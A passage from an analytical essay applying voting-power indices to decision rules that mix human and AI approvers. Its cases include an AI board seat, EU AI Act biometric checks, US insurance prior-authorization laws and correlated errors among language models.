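Symmetry also explains why the Penrose–Banzhaf measure is one half under both rules. Napel describes a "transfer property", by which a member's scores in two games add up to the same total as that member's scores in the games' meet and join. The person would score 1 if they decided alone and 0 if the AI system decided alone. The meet and join of those two games are the "and" and "or" chains, so the person's scores in the two chains also add up to 1, split equally. If an organisation replaced the "and"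 rule with the "or" rule, the person would lose their veto but none of the scores would change.

With four AI gates in an "and" chain, the human share falls to 20 per cent and the Penrose–Banzhaf measure to 1/16. The person can still veto anything, but can't get anything approved unless all four AI systems also agree. Whether that matters depends on whether it is worse to approve something wrongly or to block it wrongly. An organisation may want this arrangement for releasing dangerous chemicals, but it would be alarming for releasing emergency aid.

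Leech's examples of "or" rules are a fire alarm, which anyone can raise alone, and a shared stream, which any one of several farmers can pollute. Each person has a power to initiate of 1 and very little power to prevent. Many theorists exclude such rules because a group and its opponents could both win, which makes no sense if the winners are dividing a single prize. Leech calls the exclusion "little more than a bad habit" when the question is who can cause an action, and an "or" chain with an AI gate is a good reason to drop it.

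### When a gate is a committee

A gate can be a committee, as when a stock market sale needs the approval of both the board and the Government. For nested bodies, Leech multiplies a member's Penrose–Banzhaf measure inside the committee by the committee's measure in the larger body. The Government is the only other voter and says yes half the time, so the board's measure is 1/2. With a casting vote, SKAI's score on such a sale is 0.234 × 1/2, or 0.117.

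By Coleman's measures, SKAI loses power to initiate a sale but not to prevent one. It could still have defeated 23.4 per cent of the sales that pass. Its power to initiate drops from 0.234 to 0.078, because a yes from SKAI has no effect when the Government refuses.

This treats the Government as an independent voter, although its head, Olzhas Bektenov, chairs the board. If the Government always votes as Bektenov did, a sale needs the chair and any three other members. SKAI's score is again 0.117, but its power to prevent falls to 0.152, because a larger group can now pass a sale the chair wants.

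### Two people to confirm a face

Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act requires an "and" chain for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it (European Commission, *Article 14*, text as of 27 July 2026).

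The two people can only confirm a match that the AI system has returned, so the chain has three members, each with a veto. Each member has a third of the power on either index, which makes the human share two thirds. The two people can reject any match but can't produce one, so they never review a wanted person whom the system fails to recognise.

The words "at least two" affect the calculation. Suppose an organisation has ten qualified checkers and any two of them can confirm a match, even if others disagree. The system still has a veto, but no single checker does. On the Shapley–Shubik index the people's share falls from 67 to 18 per cent, although five times as many people are eligible to check. The ten checkers can still stop any match by refusing together, but an organisation that wants each check to count should name the two people in advance, so that nobody can keep asking checkers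 until a second one agrees.

Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum authorities need not follow the two-person rule where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. If one officer confirms each match instead, the human share is a half. If an authority acts with no separate confirmation, the AI system's approval is the only one required. Article 14 would still require that the people overseeing the system can override or stop it, but they would not have to approve each case.

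None of this is binding yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation of 2026, moved the start date for these systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Types of system already on the market by the cut-off date are exempt until their design changes significantly.

### Health insurance and the right to refuse

Health insurers in the United States often require prior authorization, meaning that a doctor must get the insurer's agreement before a treatment. In several states, an AI system may now approve these requests but may not refuse them on its own.

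Georgia's SB 544 is the clearest case. Holland & Knight (2026) reports that the law, effective from 1 January 2027, lets insurers use AI to automate tasks and take part in authorization decisions, but doesn't let the AI issue an adverse determination unless a licensed provider reviews and approves it. If an insurer lets its AI approve requests alone and sends the rest to a clinician, the two form an "or" chain, in which a request succeeds if either approves it.

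If the action is approval, the clinician's power to prevent it is only 1/3, which seems low for a law meant to protect patients. If the action is denial, the same procedure is an "and" chain, because a denial requires both the AI system and the clinician to refuse. The two measures then swap, and the clinician can prevent every denial. The analyst therefore has to name the action before quoting either measure. For these laws the sensible choice is denial, the outcome that worried the legislators. Georgia's clinicians can't stop an AI system from approving a useless treatment, but the insurer bears much of that cost and can switch the system off.

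California's SB 1120 is harder to model. The governor signed it in September 2024 and it took effect in January 2025, according to Fenwick's *California's SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review*. The California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025) gives two rules. An AI tool may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity, and only a licensed physician or other qualified professional may determine medical necessity. The first rule alone would allow an "or" chain, in which either the AI system or the clinician can approve care. On a literal reading of the second, a finding that a treatment *is* necessary also needs a clinician, so the clinician decides alone and the AI system advises without a vote. The analyst should model both games until a regulator or court settles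 the question.

Texas avoids this ambiguity because the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 815* defines an adverse determination as a finding that care is not medically necessary or appropriate, or is experimental, which excludes approvals. The state's insurance department told a reporter that it knew of health plans using AI to process and approve claims but of none using it to deny them, according to NewsNation's *Texas legislation considers AI rules for health insurance claims*.

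The laws also differ in how much an AI system may contribute to a refusal. The American Medical Association reports that Texas forbids automated systems to make an adverse determination "wholly or partly", while Nebraska forbids only denials based solely on an algorithm. Arizona requires the insurer's medical director to review each denial personally. Washington's SB 5395, in force since 11 June 2026, lets only licensed clinicians deny a request as medically unnecessary and requires them to look at the specific clinical issues, according to the National Law Review. All four laws can produce the same simple game, because a list of winning coalitions shows who must agree, not how they reached their opinion.

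The model also leaves out delay. An AI system that neither approves a request nor passes it on has in practice refused it, without casting a no vote. For this reason, California bars AI tools from delaying care, and Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* notes that in Washington AI can't be the sole means of delaying care.

### Gates that screen cases

The indices don't depend on the order of the gates, but the people who work at them have to consider it, because a gate that screens cases determines which cases reach the next one.

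In an "and" chain of four AI systems followed by one person, where each gate approves half of its cases at random, only one case in sixteen reaches the person. The person decides every case that arrives, which looks like complete control to them, but their Penrose–Banzhaf measure is 1/16, the fraction of all cases that reach them. The measure would also be 1/16 if the person came first. They would then see every case, but in fifteen out of sixteen at least one AI system would refuse, whatever the person had done.

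Real screening is not random, which makes the last person's job harder. Suppose programmers submit 1,000 changes, of which 100 are harmful, and an AI reviewer passes 95 per cent of the good changes and 10 per cent of the harmful ones. An engineer then receives 865 changes, of which 10 are harmful. The proportion of harmful changes has dropped from one in ten to about one in 87, so the engineer may start to approve by habit. The engineer also never sees the 45 good changes that the reviewer refused. If the reviewer systematically refused a certain kind of change, the engineer could not tell from the changes that got through.

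In an "or" chain, human reviewers instead miss the AI's mistaken approvals. Georgia's clinicians would see only the requests that the AI system did not approve.

An organisation can reduce the effect by sending a random sample of refusals to a person who may overrule them. If one in ten refusals by a single AI gate goes to the engineer, the engineer's Penrose–Banzhaf measure rises from 0.5 to 0.55 and the AI system's falls to 0.45. The AI system's power to prevent drops from 1 to 0.82, so it no longer has a true veto. These changes are modest, but the sample also gives the organisation its only direct evidence of what the gate refuses.

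### How the indices disagree about vetoes

When only some members have a veto, the indices can differ greatly, and the UN Security Council is the standard example. *Measuring Concentration of Power in Approval Voting Games* (Abe, 2026) reports that a permanent member has about 100 times the power of an elected one on the Shapley–Shubik index, 10 times on the Banzhaf index and 2.5 times on the Deegan–Packel index.

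The third index, which John Deegan and Edward Packel proposed in 1978, counts only minimal winning coalitions. It treats them as equally likely and divides the credit for each one equally among its members. The Council has 210 such coalitions, each made up of the five permanent members and four elected ones. Each permanent member belongs to all 210 and receives 11.1 per cent of the power, while each elected member belongs to 84 and receives 4.4 per cent.

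On the Banzhaf index, an elected member has 84 swings, one for each way that exactly three of the other nine elected members can join the five permanent members. A permanent member has a swing in all 848 winning coalitions, including those with more votes than they need, so it has about 10.1 times as many swings as an elected member.

The Shapley–Shubik index gives very large coalitions much more weight. A permanent member can block a resolution that all fourteen others support, and this single case has a weight of 1/15. Each of an elected member's swings has a weight of 1/45,045. The index gives an elected member 0.19 per cent of the power and a permanent member 19.6 per cent.

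The ratios all measure relative power, so they don't show that a permanent member can block any resolution. Coleman's power to prevent does, with a value of 1 for a permanent member and 0.099 for an elected one. The Penrose–Banzhaf measure of a permanent member is only 0.052, because if all fifteen members voted at random, the Council would pass just 2.6 per cent of its resolutions and there would seldom be anything to block.

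Abe warns that critics of a rule can choose the index that makes power look concentrated, while its supporters can choose the one that makes it look spread out. An AI veto leaves even more room for choice. Suppose every code change needs approval from an AI scan and any one of ten engineers. The engineers' combined share is 50 per cent on the Deegan–Packel index, 9 per cent on the Shapley–Shubik index and 1 per cent on the normalised Banzhaf index. A company could quote the first figure and a critic the last, and both figures would be correctly calculated. It is more informative to report that the scan has a veto, that no single engineer does, and that the ten engineers have one if they act together.

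### Abe's measure of concentration

Abe proposes replacing the competing ratios with a single measure of how unevenly a rule distributes power, the sum of all members' squared Deegan–Packel shares. Economists measure market concentration the same way, by adding up the squares of firms' market shares. The sum is 1, its maximum, when one member is a dictator, and 1/n when a body has n equal members.

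Abe derives the formula from four conditions. First, a rule that requires every member's approval has the same concentration as one that lets any single member approve. Second, two people who must agree have half the concentration of one person deciding alone. Third, adding a dummy does not change the concentration. Fourth, the concentration of any rule can be calculated by drawing pairs of minimal winning coalitions, averaging the concentration that each would have by itself, and reducing the result according to how little the two overlap. Concentration is therefore higher when the same members appear in many of the coalitions.

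The Security Council has a concentration score of 0.0815, about the same as a body of twelve equal members. Abe also examines a 2005 proposal by Brazil, Germany, India and Japan to enlarge the Council to 11 permanent and 14 elected members. The proposal left the voting thresholds open, so Abe tries every combination. All of them give a lower concentration than today's rule, even when all eleven permanent members must agree.

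That last result shows a limit of the measure. Six additional vetoes would make the Council much less able to act, yet power would count as less concentrated because more countries held a veto. Abe acknowledges the problem with another example. In a committee of nine, power is equally concentrated whether all members must agree or a simple majority decides, though proposals pass far more easily under majority rule. Abe calls for a separate measure of this "decisiveness". Coleman's power of a body to act already covers much of it, with a value of 1/512 under unanimity and 1/2 under simple majority.

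The choice of the Deegan–Packel index matters too. Abe considers squaring Shapley–Shubik shares instead, which satisfies every condition except the one about averaging. The Security Council would then score about 0.19, close to the score of a body with five equal members. So the measure that was supposed to settle the disagreement between the indices still depends on which index it uses, and the case for 0.0815 depends on accepting the averaging condition. A known flaw of the Deegan–Packel index is that it can give a member with fewer votes a higher score than one with more. In Napel's committee with votes of 35, 20, 15, 15 and 15 and a quota of 51, it gives 15 per cent to the member with 20 votes and 18.3 per cent to each member with 15.

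The measure is of little help for a hybrid board. Seven equal people have a concentration of 0.143. When SKAI joins and the chair breaks ties, the concentration falls to 0.126, so adding an AI member looks like a healthier spread of power. The casting vote doubles the chair's influence but barely changes the result, which would be 0.125 without it. The formula treats human and AI members alike, so an analyst could use it to check whether power is concentrated but not whether people hold it.

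### Models for hierarchies

Most organisations also have layers of authority, in which some members need permission from others before they can act. Gilles, Owen and van den Brink (1992) add these layers to an ordinary game in *Games with Permission Structures*. The analyst lists what each group could achieve if nobody needed permission, then records who is whose superior. A group can then achieve only what its authorised members could, meaning those whose superiors, all the way up, also belong to the group. Each member's power is their Shapley value in this restricted game.

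In an example office with three levels, a buyer places orders and reports to a manager and an AI reviewer, who both report to a director. Everyone except the reviewer is human. Without the hierarchy, the buyer could place any order alone and would have all the power. Under the 1992 model, the buyer needs permission from every superior. Under a later variant, the buyer needs permission from only one superior at each level. The table shows the shares of power in per cent.

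| Rule | Buyer | Manager | AI reviewer | Director | People together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No permission needed | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Manager, AI reviewer and director must all agree | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 75 |
| Director and either the manager or the AI reviewer must agree | 41.7 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 41.7 | 91.7 |

The AI reviewer's Penrose–Banzhaf measure is 1/8 whether both middle gates must agree or either is enough. Its power to prevent is 1 under the first rule and 1/3 under the second, so, as in the two-gate chain, the reviewer loses its veto while its Penrose–Banzhaf measure stays the same.

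This model covers who can stop a particular order. Hu and Shapley (2003), in *On Authority Distributions in Organizations*, ask who controls the controllers. They give every member a separate simple game, called a command game, whose winning coalitions are the groups that can determine what that member does. Some groups can give the member orders. Others can only grant or refuse approval, so they win only together with the member. The Shapley–Shubik index then says how much of member i's behaviour each member j controls, a figure written P(i, j). A member's total authority π satisfies

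πⱼ = Σ πᵢ × P(i, j)

where Σ adds up the terms for all members i, and the π values add up to 1. Members therefore gain authority by controlling others who themselves have authority.

Suppose the office's director answers to nobody and can give orders to the manager and the AI reviewer. The buyer needs approval from both the manager and the AI reviewer, so the three of them each control a third of the buyer's conduct. Solving the equation gives the director all the authority and everyone else none, because every line of control ends with the director. The result is the same for Samruk-Kazyna if the Government controls every director, which matches the view that the Government is the only real player.

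If the company also requires the director to get the AI reviewer's agreement before acting, the director and the AI reviewer each control half of the director's conduct. The AI reviewer's authority then rises from zero to a third, even though the director still instructs it.

If an outside vendor sets the reviewer's instructions and answers to nobody, the vendor ends up with all the authority, even if the reviewer controls just 1 per cent of the director's conduct. This is because the equation traces control through any number of steps, and no authority passes from the vendor back to anyone else. The result is a poor description of who decides this month's orders, but a useful warning about a chain in which every human approval depends on a system that nobody in the company controls. If the company could cancel the contract, so that the director and the vendor each controlled half of the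 vendor's conduct, they would each have 40 per cent of the authority and the AI reviewer would have 20 per cent.

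## Votes that are not independent coin tosses

The Penrose–Banzhaf scores in the previous sections treat every member's vote as a separate coin toss. Four AI seats running on the same model don't vote independently, and neither do people who have read the same board papers. To see how much this matters, an analyst has to look at the probability assumptions behind the two indices.

### Straffin's two models

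Straffin showed in 1977 that both indices measure how likely a member is to be pivotal, under different assumptions about the other voters. Petróczy and Csató (2026) set out his two models in *Voting power in the Council of the European Union*. Each member has some probability p of voting yes, which nobody knows in advance. In the independence model, each member's p is a separate random number between 0 and 1. In the homogeneity model, all members share one random p. Petróczy and Csató describe this shared p as the proposal's "level of acceptability". When it is close to 1, nearly everyone likes the proposal, and when it is around 0.5, the proposal is controversial.

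Under independence, each member's probability p of voting yes averages one half and is independent of the others, so each vote is in effect a fair coin toss. Every group of yes voters among the other n − 1 members then has the same probability, 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, which is the weight in the Penrose–Banzhaf formula. *Local Monotonicity of Voting Power* (Braham and Steffen, 2002) cites a result by Leech that the values of p need not be evenly spread, as long as they average one half.

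Homogeneity takes one more step. For a known p, the probability that a particular group of s other members votes yes and the remaining n − s − 1 vote no is pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ⁻¹. Since p is unknown, the analyst averages this over all values from 0 to 1:

∫₀¹ pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ⁻¹ dp = s! × (n − s − 1)! / n!

The right-hand side is the weight in the Shapley–Shubik formula. Summing it over a member's swings gives that member's Shapley–Shubik index, without assuming that voters divide a prize or line up in some order.

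When members share a leaning, one member's yes vote means that the leaning is probably towards yes, which raises the chance that the next member also votes yes from 1/2 to 2/3. On Samruk-Kazyna's eight-member board, every number of yes votes among the other seven members, from 0 to 7, becomes equally likely. The chance of three or four yes votes falls from 55 per cent with coin tosses to 25 per cent with a shared leaning. If the chair breaks ties, SKAI can change the outcome only when three or four of the others vote yes, so its probability of being pivotal falls from 23.4 to 10.7 per cent.

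Petróczy and Csató prefer homogeneity for the EU Council, because support for a bill from some countries makes support from others more likely. Haimanko (2025), in *On subgame consistency of the Shapley-Shubik power index*, gives the case for coin tosses, which is that equal chances represent complete ignorance of voters' preferences, and this seems right for a measure that is supposed to ignore those preferences. Haimanko also lists objections to the usual story in which members line up to vote yes. The ballot may be secret or simultaneous, some members may never be persuaded, and if the voting is visible, members will try to take the pivotal place in the line.

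*Generalized roll-call model for the Shapley-Shubik index* (Kurz, 2016) avoids some of these problems by using a different way of ordering the votes. Members vote yes or no in random order until one vote settles the result. The probability that a given member casts that vote equals that member's Shapley–Shubik index whenever the probability of a voting pattern depends only on the number of yes votes. Coin tosses meet this condition. So if Samruk-Kazyna's directors tossed coins in a random order, SKAI would settle the result 10.7 per cent of the time and be pivotal 23.4 per cent of the time. Several members can be pivotal in the same vote, but only one can settle it.

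### Several seats on one model

Samruk-Kazyna has only one AI member, so AI votes cannot coincide there. They can on a board of five people and four AIs, with one vote each and a quota of five. If all nine vote independently, each member is pivotal when the other eight split 4–4. This happens in 70 of 256 cases, so each member scores 0.273. People hold 55.6 per cent of the power on both indices, the same as their share of the seats.

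Now suppose that all four AI seats use the same model with the same instructions and always vote alike, forming a bloc of four votes. The bloc is pivotal in 30 of the 32 ways five people can vote, all except the two in which they are unanimous. Each person is pivotal in only 2 of the 32 ways the bloc and the other four people can vote, when the bloc votes one way and those four all vote the other way.

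The scores are therefore 30/32 for the bloc and 2/32 for each person, which add up to 40/32. The five people cast five of the nine votes, but their share of power on the normalised Banzhaf index is 10/40, or 25 per cent. On the Shapley–Shubik index, the bloc brings the total to at least 5 if it comes second, third, fourth or fifth among the six voters, so it has two thirds of the power and the people have one third.

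Scoring the four AI seats separately would hide this. If the analyst changes one AI vote and holds the other three fixed, the result changes in only 10 of 64 cases, a score of 0.156. But the other three would never stay fixed, because the same model casts all four votes.

Real AI seats may fall between the two extremes. If the four AI seats vote identically on half of the motions and independently on the other half, a person's score is the average of 0.063 and 0.273, or about 0.17.

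Braham and Steffen describe another middle case, Straffin's partial homogeneity, in which the analyst sorts members into groups and gives each group its own shared leaning. If the four AI seats form one group and the people stay independent, every number of AI yes votes from 0 to 4 is equally likely. However four of the people vote, exactly one of those five numbers brings the total to 4 and makes the remaining person pivotal, so each person scores 0.2. Each AI seat scores 0.234 with the same voting weight. Braham and Steffen cite such violations to dispute the rule that more voting weight must never mean less power. In their view, the value of a member's vote also depends on how many others tend to vote the same way.

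| How the four AI seats vote | Each person's score | Result goes against most of the people |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.273 | 21.5% of votes |
| With a shared leaning | 0.200 | 31.3% |
| As one on half of the motions | 0.168 | 34.2% |
| Always as one | 0.063 | 46.9% |

If the people had no influence, the last column would be 50 per cent. The bottom row is close to that, even though people have a majority of the seats. A rule that also required a majority of the people would stop the bloc from passing motions against them. The settled share is 6.3 per cent in all four rows because it counts only results that no combination of AI votes could change.

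### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Giving AI seats to different vendors may not make their votes independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. They used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the other with 349 models and 12,032 questions. On the first leaderboard, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had picked wrong options at random. On the second, they did so 42.3 per cent of the time, compared with an expected 12.7 per cent.

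Two models from the same company agreed 2.2 percentage points more often on the first leaderboard and 6.6 points more often on the second. Pairs of more accurate models also made the same mistakes more often, even when they came from different companies. Buying the best model from each vendor may therefore be a poor way to get independent votes. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

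Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market, which works like an "or" chain because an applicant needs only one firm to say yes. Each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With independent rankings, 0.3 per cent of applicants would have received no interview. In the simulation, about 20 per cent received none, roughly the share expected with five or six independent firms.

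Committees that vote by majority have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The right answer for each of the 1,000 pairs was the majority view of 100 human annotators. Kohli recorded whether each model was right or wrong on each item and measured how closely these records matched. The average correlation r between two models was 0.391, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 identical. A formula from survey statistics turns this into a number of independent votes, where k is the number of voters:

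effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For nine models the result is 2.18 effective votes. Adding more models with the same correlation, r, could never raise it above 1/r, about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The majority was right 72 per cent of the time, but independent voters of the same quality would be expected to be right about 94 per cent of the time. The shared difficulty of the items explained only 6.8 per cent of that gap. Kohli found 5.79 effective votes for human annotators on the same data, so people's errors also overlap, but much less.

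Other tasks have produced even higher correlations. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) finds an average error correlation of 0.771 among forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) covers Fermi estimation, the rough estimation of unknown quantities. Errors correlate at 0.591 between different small models and at 0.906 between separate answers from the same model.

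The table applies Kohli's formula to four AI seats. The comparison is rough because Kohli's correlation concerns whether answers are right or wrong, while the other correlations concern the size of an error.

| Source of the correlation | Error correlation | Effective votes of four seats |
|---|---|---|
| Human forecasters, range cited in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 0.1 to 0.3 | 3.1 to 2.1 |
| Models from seven families judging sentences, Kohli | 0.391 | 1.8 |
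| Different small models estimating quantities, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | 0.591 | 1.4 |
| Three vendors' models forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 0.771 | 1.2 |
| One small model answering separately, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | 0.906 | 1.1 |

Seats on different models are therefore more independent than copies of one model, but four of them are worth fewer than two independent votes.

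Researchers disagree about how much more often models from the same family make the same errors. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) argues that such models tend to share training data and failures. In its example, a mixed group with an average accuracy of 72 per cent answers correctly, while a group averaging 81 per cent, made up mostly of GPT models, does not. But *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* finds no clear difference between pairs from the same family and other pairs. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a judge from Google's Gemma family and a large Qwen model from Alibaba made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes.

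*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on AI systems that write and test software, argues that different vendor names are weak evidence of independence because vendors train on overlapping public text, sometimes build on the same base models and test against the same benchmarks. It recommends measuring the correlation between models directly, and again whenever a vendor updates its model. This is sound advice for a board too, since the effects of model family found so far are small and inconsistent.

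Mixing models doesn't guarantee better decisions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent, even though at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent.

### From shared errors to shared votes

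Voting power depends on how often votes coincide, and good models can vote almost as a bloc without sharing many mistakes, because they also agree when they are right. Suppose two models each judge yes-or-no questions correctly 90 per cent of the time. They would agree on 82 per cent of the questions if their errors were independent, and on 89 per cent if their errors had Kohli's correlation of 0.391.

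Shared mistakes among the AI seats matter more than shared right answers, which do little harm because people who also see the right answer will vote the same way. A wrong decision on the nine-member board needs five wrong votes, so if all four AI seats are wrong, one mistaken person is enough. If each of the five people independently errs one time in ten, at least one will be wrong 41 per cent of the time. Four AI seats that erred independently at the same rate would all be wrong on one motion in 10,000.

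Many board motions have no right answer, so errors on them can't be counted. The organisation can instead give the same motions to every candidate model and count how often the votes match. If the AI seats vote as one on some motions and toss separate coins on the rest, the fraction of motions on which they vote as one equals the correlation between any two AI votes. With a correlation of 0.391, for example, each person on the nine-member board would score about 0.19.

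### The dispute over a priori scores

These adjustments depend on information about the voters, which a priori scores exclude by design. Political scientists have argued for decades about whether this omission makes the scores useless.

Garrett and Tsebelis (1999), in *Why Resist the Temptation to Apply Power Indices to the European Union?*, object that power indices either leave out what governments want or include it in ways that give unstable and misleading results. They also argue that the indices can't capture the strategy built into the EU's procedures, especially the power to set the agenda. A committee of three with one vote each illustrates the first objection. If the members' opinions always run from cautious to bold in the same order, the middle member is on the winning side of every vote, but both indices give all three the same power.

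Felsenthal and Machover reply that an a priori score describes the decision rule as an "empty shell", and that preferences change too often to guide the design of a constitution. Britain and Spain may hold very different views on fishing and similar views on the next item. They accept that a study of actual power must include preferences, but want it to use the same model of the voting rule as the a priori score, so that analysts can compare a member's actual power with the power that comes from the rule alone. They also reject the objection about procedures, because analysts can combine simple games to model complicated procedures.

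Felsenthal and Machover support this with a measure that some of their opponents had proposed. It compares the average distance between the outcome a member wants and the outcome the body chooses with the same distance for a dummy. They prove that if one knows nothing about the voters, and the possible outcomes are arranged symmetrically, this measure equals the Penrose–Banzhaf measure multiplied by a constant, which is 1 when there are only two possible outcomes. An analyst can then add information about preferences step by step. Felsenthal and Machover concede that choosing the set of outcomes and their probabilities is not easy, and that these choices determine the results.

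In their rejoinder, *More Reasons to Resist the Temptation of Power Indices*, Garrett and Tsebelis (1999) object that defenders of the indices treat all possible states of the world as equally likely, so the results depend on how the future is divided into states. This is a fair criticism of any claim that the coin-toss model is neutral, but it has less force for a yes-or-no motion, where the voting rule defines the two outcomes.

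Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested the coin-toss model on election results. If a million voters tossed coins, the share for one party would typically miss 50 per cent by about 0.05 percentage points, so nearly every large election would be almost tied. Under this model, the winning margin as a percentage should shrink in proportion to n^(−0.5), where n is the number of voters. Gelman and colleagues fitted the exponent to state-level presidential results from 1960 to 2000 and got −0.16. They found that margins shrank similarly slowly as the number of voters grew in elections for the US Congress and state legislatures and in European national elections.

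They then removed the national swing from the presidential results, shuffled the congressional districts at random and grouped them into artificial states. The exponent became −0.494, almost exactly the value the coin-toss model predicts. The model had failed on the real results because voters move together when a recession or a scandal changes opinion across a whole region or country, so it overstates the influence of voters in large states.

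Their data come from electorates of thousands or millions, so they don't show that a board of eight violates the coin-toss model to the same extent. But the cause they identify does carry over, because a shared model moves AI votes together much as a scandal moves voters. In an earlier article, *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power*, Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx (2002) wrote that the indices "ultimately depend on statistical models of voting". Felsenthal and Machover can answer that election results don't refute a statement about a rule. But anyone who uses the score to recommend how many votes a large state should have is making a claim about real voters, and the evidence counts against that claim.

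### Theoretical and observed power in the Pirate Party

Members of Germany's Pirate Party voted on proposals through an online platform, LiquidFeedback, and could delegate their votes to one another. *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (Kling, Kunegis and colleagues, 2015) analysed 499,009 votes on 6,517 proposals from 2010 to 2013. A few members had collected more than a hundred delegated votes, and critics feared that these members controlled the results.

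Kling and colleagues compared three kinds of power. Theoretical power is what the indices predict from the voting weights. Potential power is how often a member's votes could have decided the result, given how everyone else voted. Exercised power is how often the result would have been different without those votes. Exercised power was on average about a third of potential power, because members with many delegated votes usually sided with the majority. Ignoring the delegated votes would have left 84.9 per cent of the results unchanged.

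Both indices underestimated potential power. The Shapley–Shubik index came closer, with a squared error of 0.903 against 1.320 for the Banzhaf index, which suggests that members shared a leaning on each proposal. The best predictor, with an error of 0.627, was a version of the Shapley–Shubik index that Kling and colleagues adjusted for members voting yes about 71 per cent of the time. Adding the same bias towards yes to the Banzhaf index, while still treating votes as independent, raised its error to 2.220.

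The laboratory study *Standard Voting Power Indices Work* gives the indices more support. Its participants held different numbers of votes and bargained in supervised online chat rooms. Two standard indices matched the measured power, while other indices and the share of votes did not. Because the participants were trading votes, the result supports the indices more as measures of bargaining strength than as measures of influence over a motion that each member judges on its merits.

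### An AI voter whose leanings can be tested

Garrett and Tsebelis's objection is stronger for an AI member than for a minister. An organisation can make an AI system vote on a thousand hypothetical motions before giving it a seat, which nobody can do with a minister. It can also change the wording, repeat each question and compare the answers with those of other candidate models. If it publishes only a score that assumes votes are independent coin tosses, it ignores evidence it could easily have collected.

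The test results would change the human members' scores but not the AI's, which is easy to misread. Take Samruk-Kazyna's board with all eight members present and no casting vote. If tests showed that SKAI approves everything, a motion would need four of the seven human votes, and each person's score would rise from 0.273 to 0.3125, the same as on a board of seven people. If SKAI rejected everything, a motion would need five, and each person's score would fall to 0.234. SKAI's own score would stay at 0.273 in both cases because it depends only on how the other members vote. That score describes only the seat, and SKAI's vote would be settled before the meeting.

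SKAI's score depends on how the people on the board tend to vote. If each director voted yes nine times in ten, independently of the others, SKAI would be pivotal in 2.3 per cent of votes, compared with 27.3 per cent under the coin-toss assumption. The board's minutes would show which figure is closer. Shenoy's *The Banzhaf Power Index for Political Games* generalises the Banzhaf index to take voters' ideologies into account.

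SKAI already holds the board's past documents, so if it were tested on old motions, its answers might only repeat what the board decided. The tests would need new motions, and someone would have to choose them. SKAI would look agreeable on a set full of routine purchases but might not on a set of disputed investments. Garrett and Tsebelis found this weakness in their opponents' treatment of uncertainty, and testing an AI system does not remove it, because the results still depend on which questions are chosen.

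Felsenthal and Machover's side has the better case for using the a priori score when an organisation is writing the rule, because the rule may outlast many versions of the model. A report on who decided things last year, or is likely to next year, should use the tested leanings instead of coin tosses. The organisation can publish both figures side by side.

The a priori calculation should also account for seats that share a model. Felsenthal and Machover define a bloc as several voters who have fused into one lasting entity, and distinguish it from a coalition that forms for a single vote. Copies of one model with the same instructions fit that definition whatever the model favours. An analyst can learn from the supply contracts that two seats share a model, without knowing the model's preferences. Braham and Steffen similarly argue that a measure can account for correlated voting and still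 be a priori.

Blocs can change while a board's members and rules stay the same. Suppose the nine-member board starts with four AI seats from different vendors that vote independently, and two of the vendors then switch to the same underlying model, so that their seats always vote alike. The board now has one voter with weight 2 and seven with weight 1, and the quota is still 5. This is the same game as Samruk-Kazyna's board with a casting vote, with the two AI seats in the chair's place. Those two seats together score 0.547, and each person's score falls from 0.273 to 0.234.

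## When human votes follow the AI's advice

A person with the final say over an AI system's recommendations has all the formal power, so every index gives the person a score of 1 and the AI system, which has no vote, a score of 0. The scores are the same whether the person studies each case or approves every recommendation unread. A non-voting AI observer on a board also scores 0, even if all the directors do what it suggests.

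The indices miss this because they start from the votes cast. By the time a director votes, any advice has already had its effect.

### Inclination and vote

In 1982 Hoede and Bakker distinguished a member's inclination from the member's vote. In Grabisch and Rusinowska's account, *A model of influence in a social network* (2010), each member starts with an inclination to say yes or no. An influence function, which describes who sways whom, turns the inclinations into votes, and the voting rule turns the votes into a result. A member has power to the extent that the result depends on the member's inclination.

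To score a member, Hoede and Bakker counted a passed proposal as +1 and a failed one as −1. They then averaged the results over the 2ⁿ⁻¹ combinations of inclinations in which that member leans yes, where n is the number of members. This formula assumes that reversing everyone's inclination always reverses the result, which is false if someone has a veto. Suppose a manager and an accountant must both approve a payment and neither influences the other. When the manager leans yes, the result is +1 if the accountant also leans yes and −1 if not, so the manager scores 0 despite having a veto.

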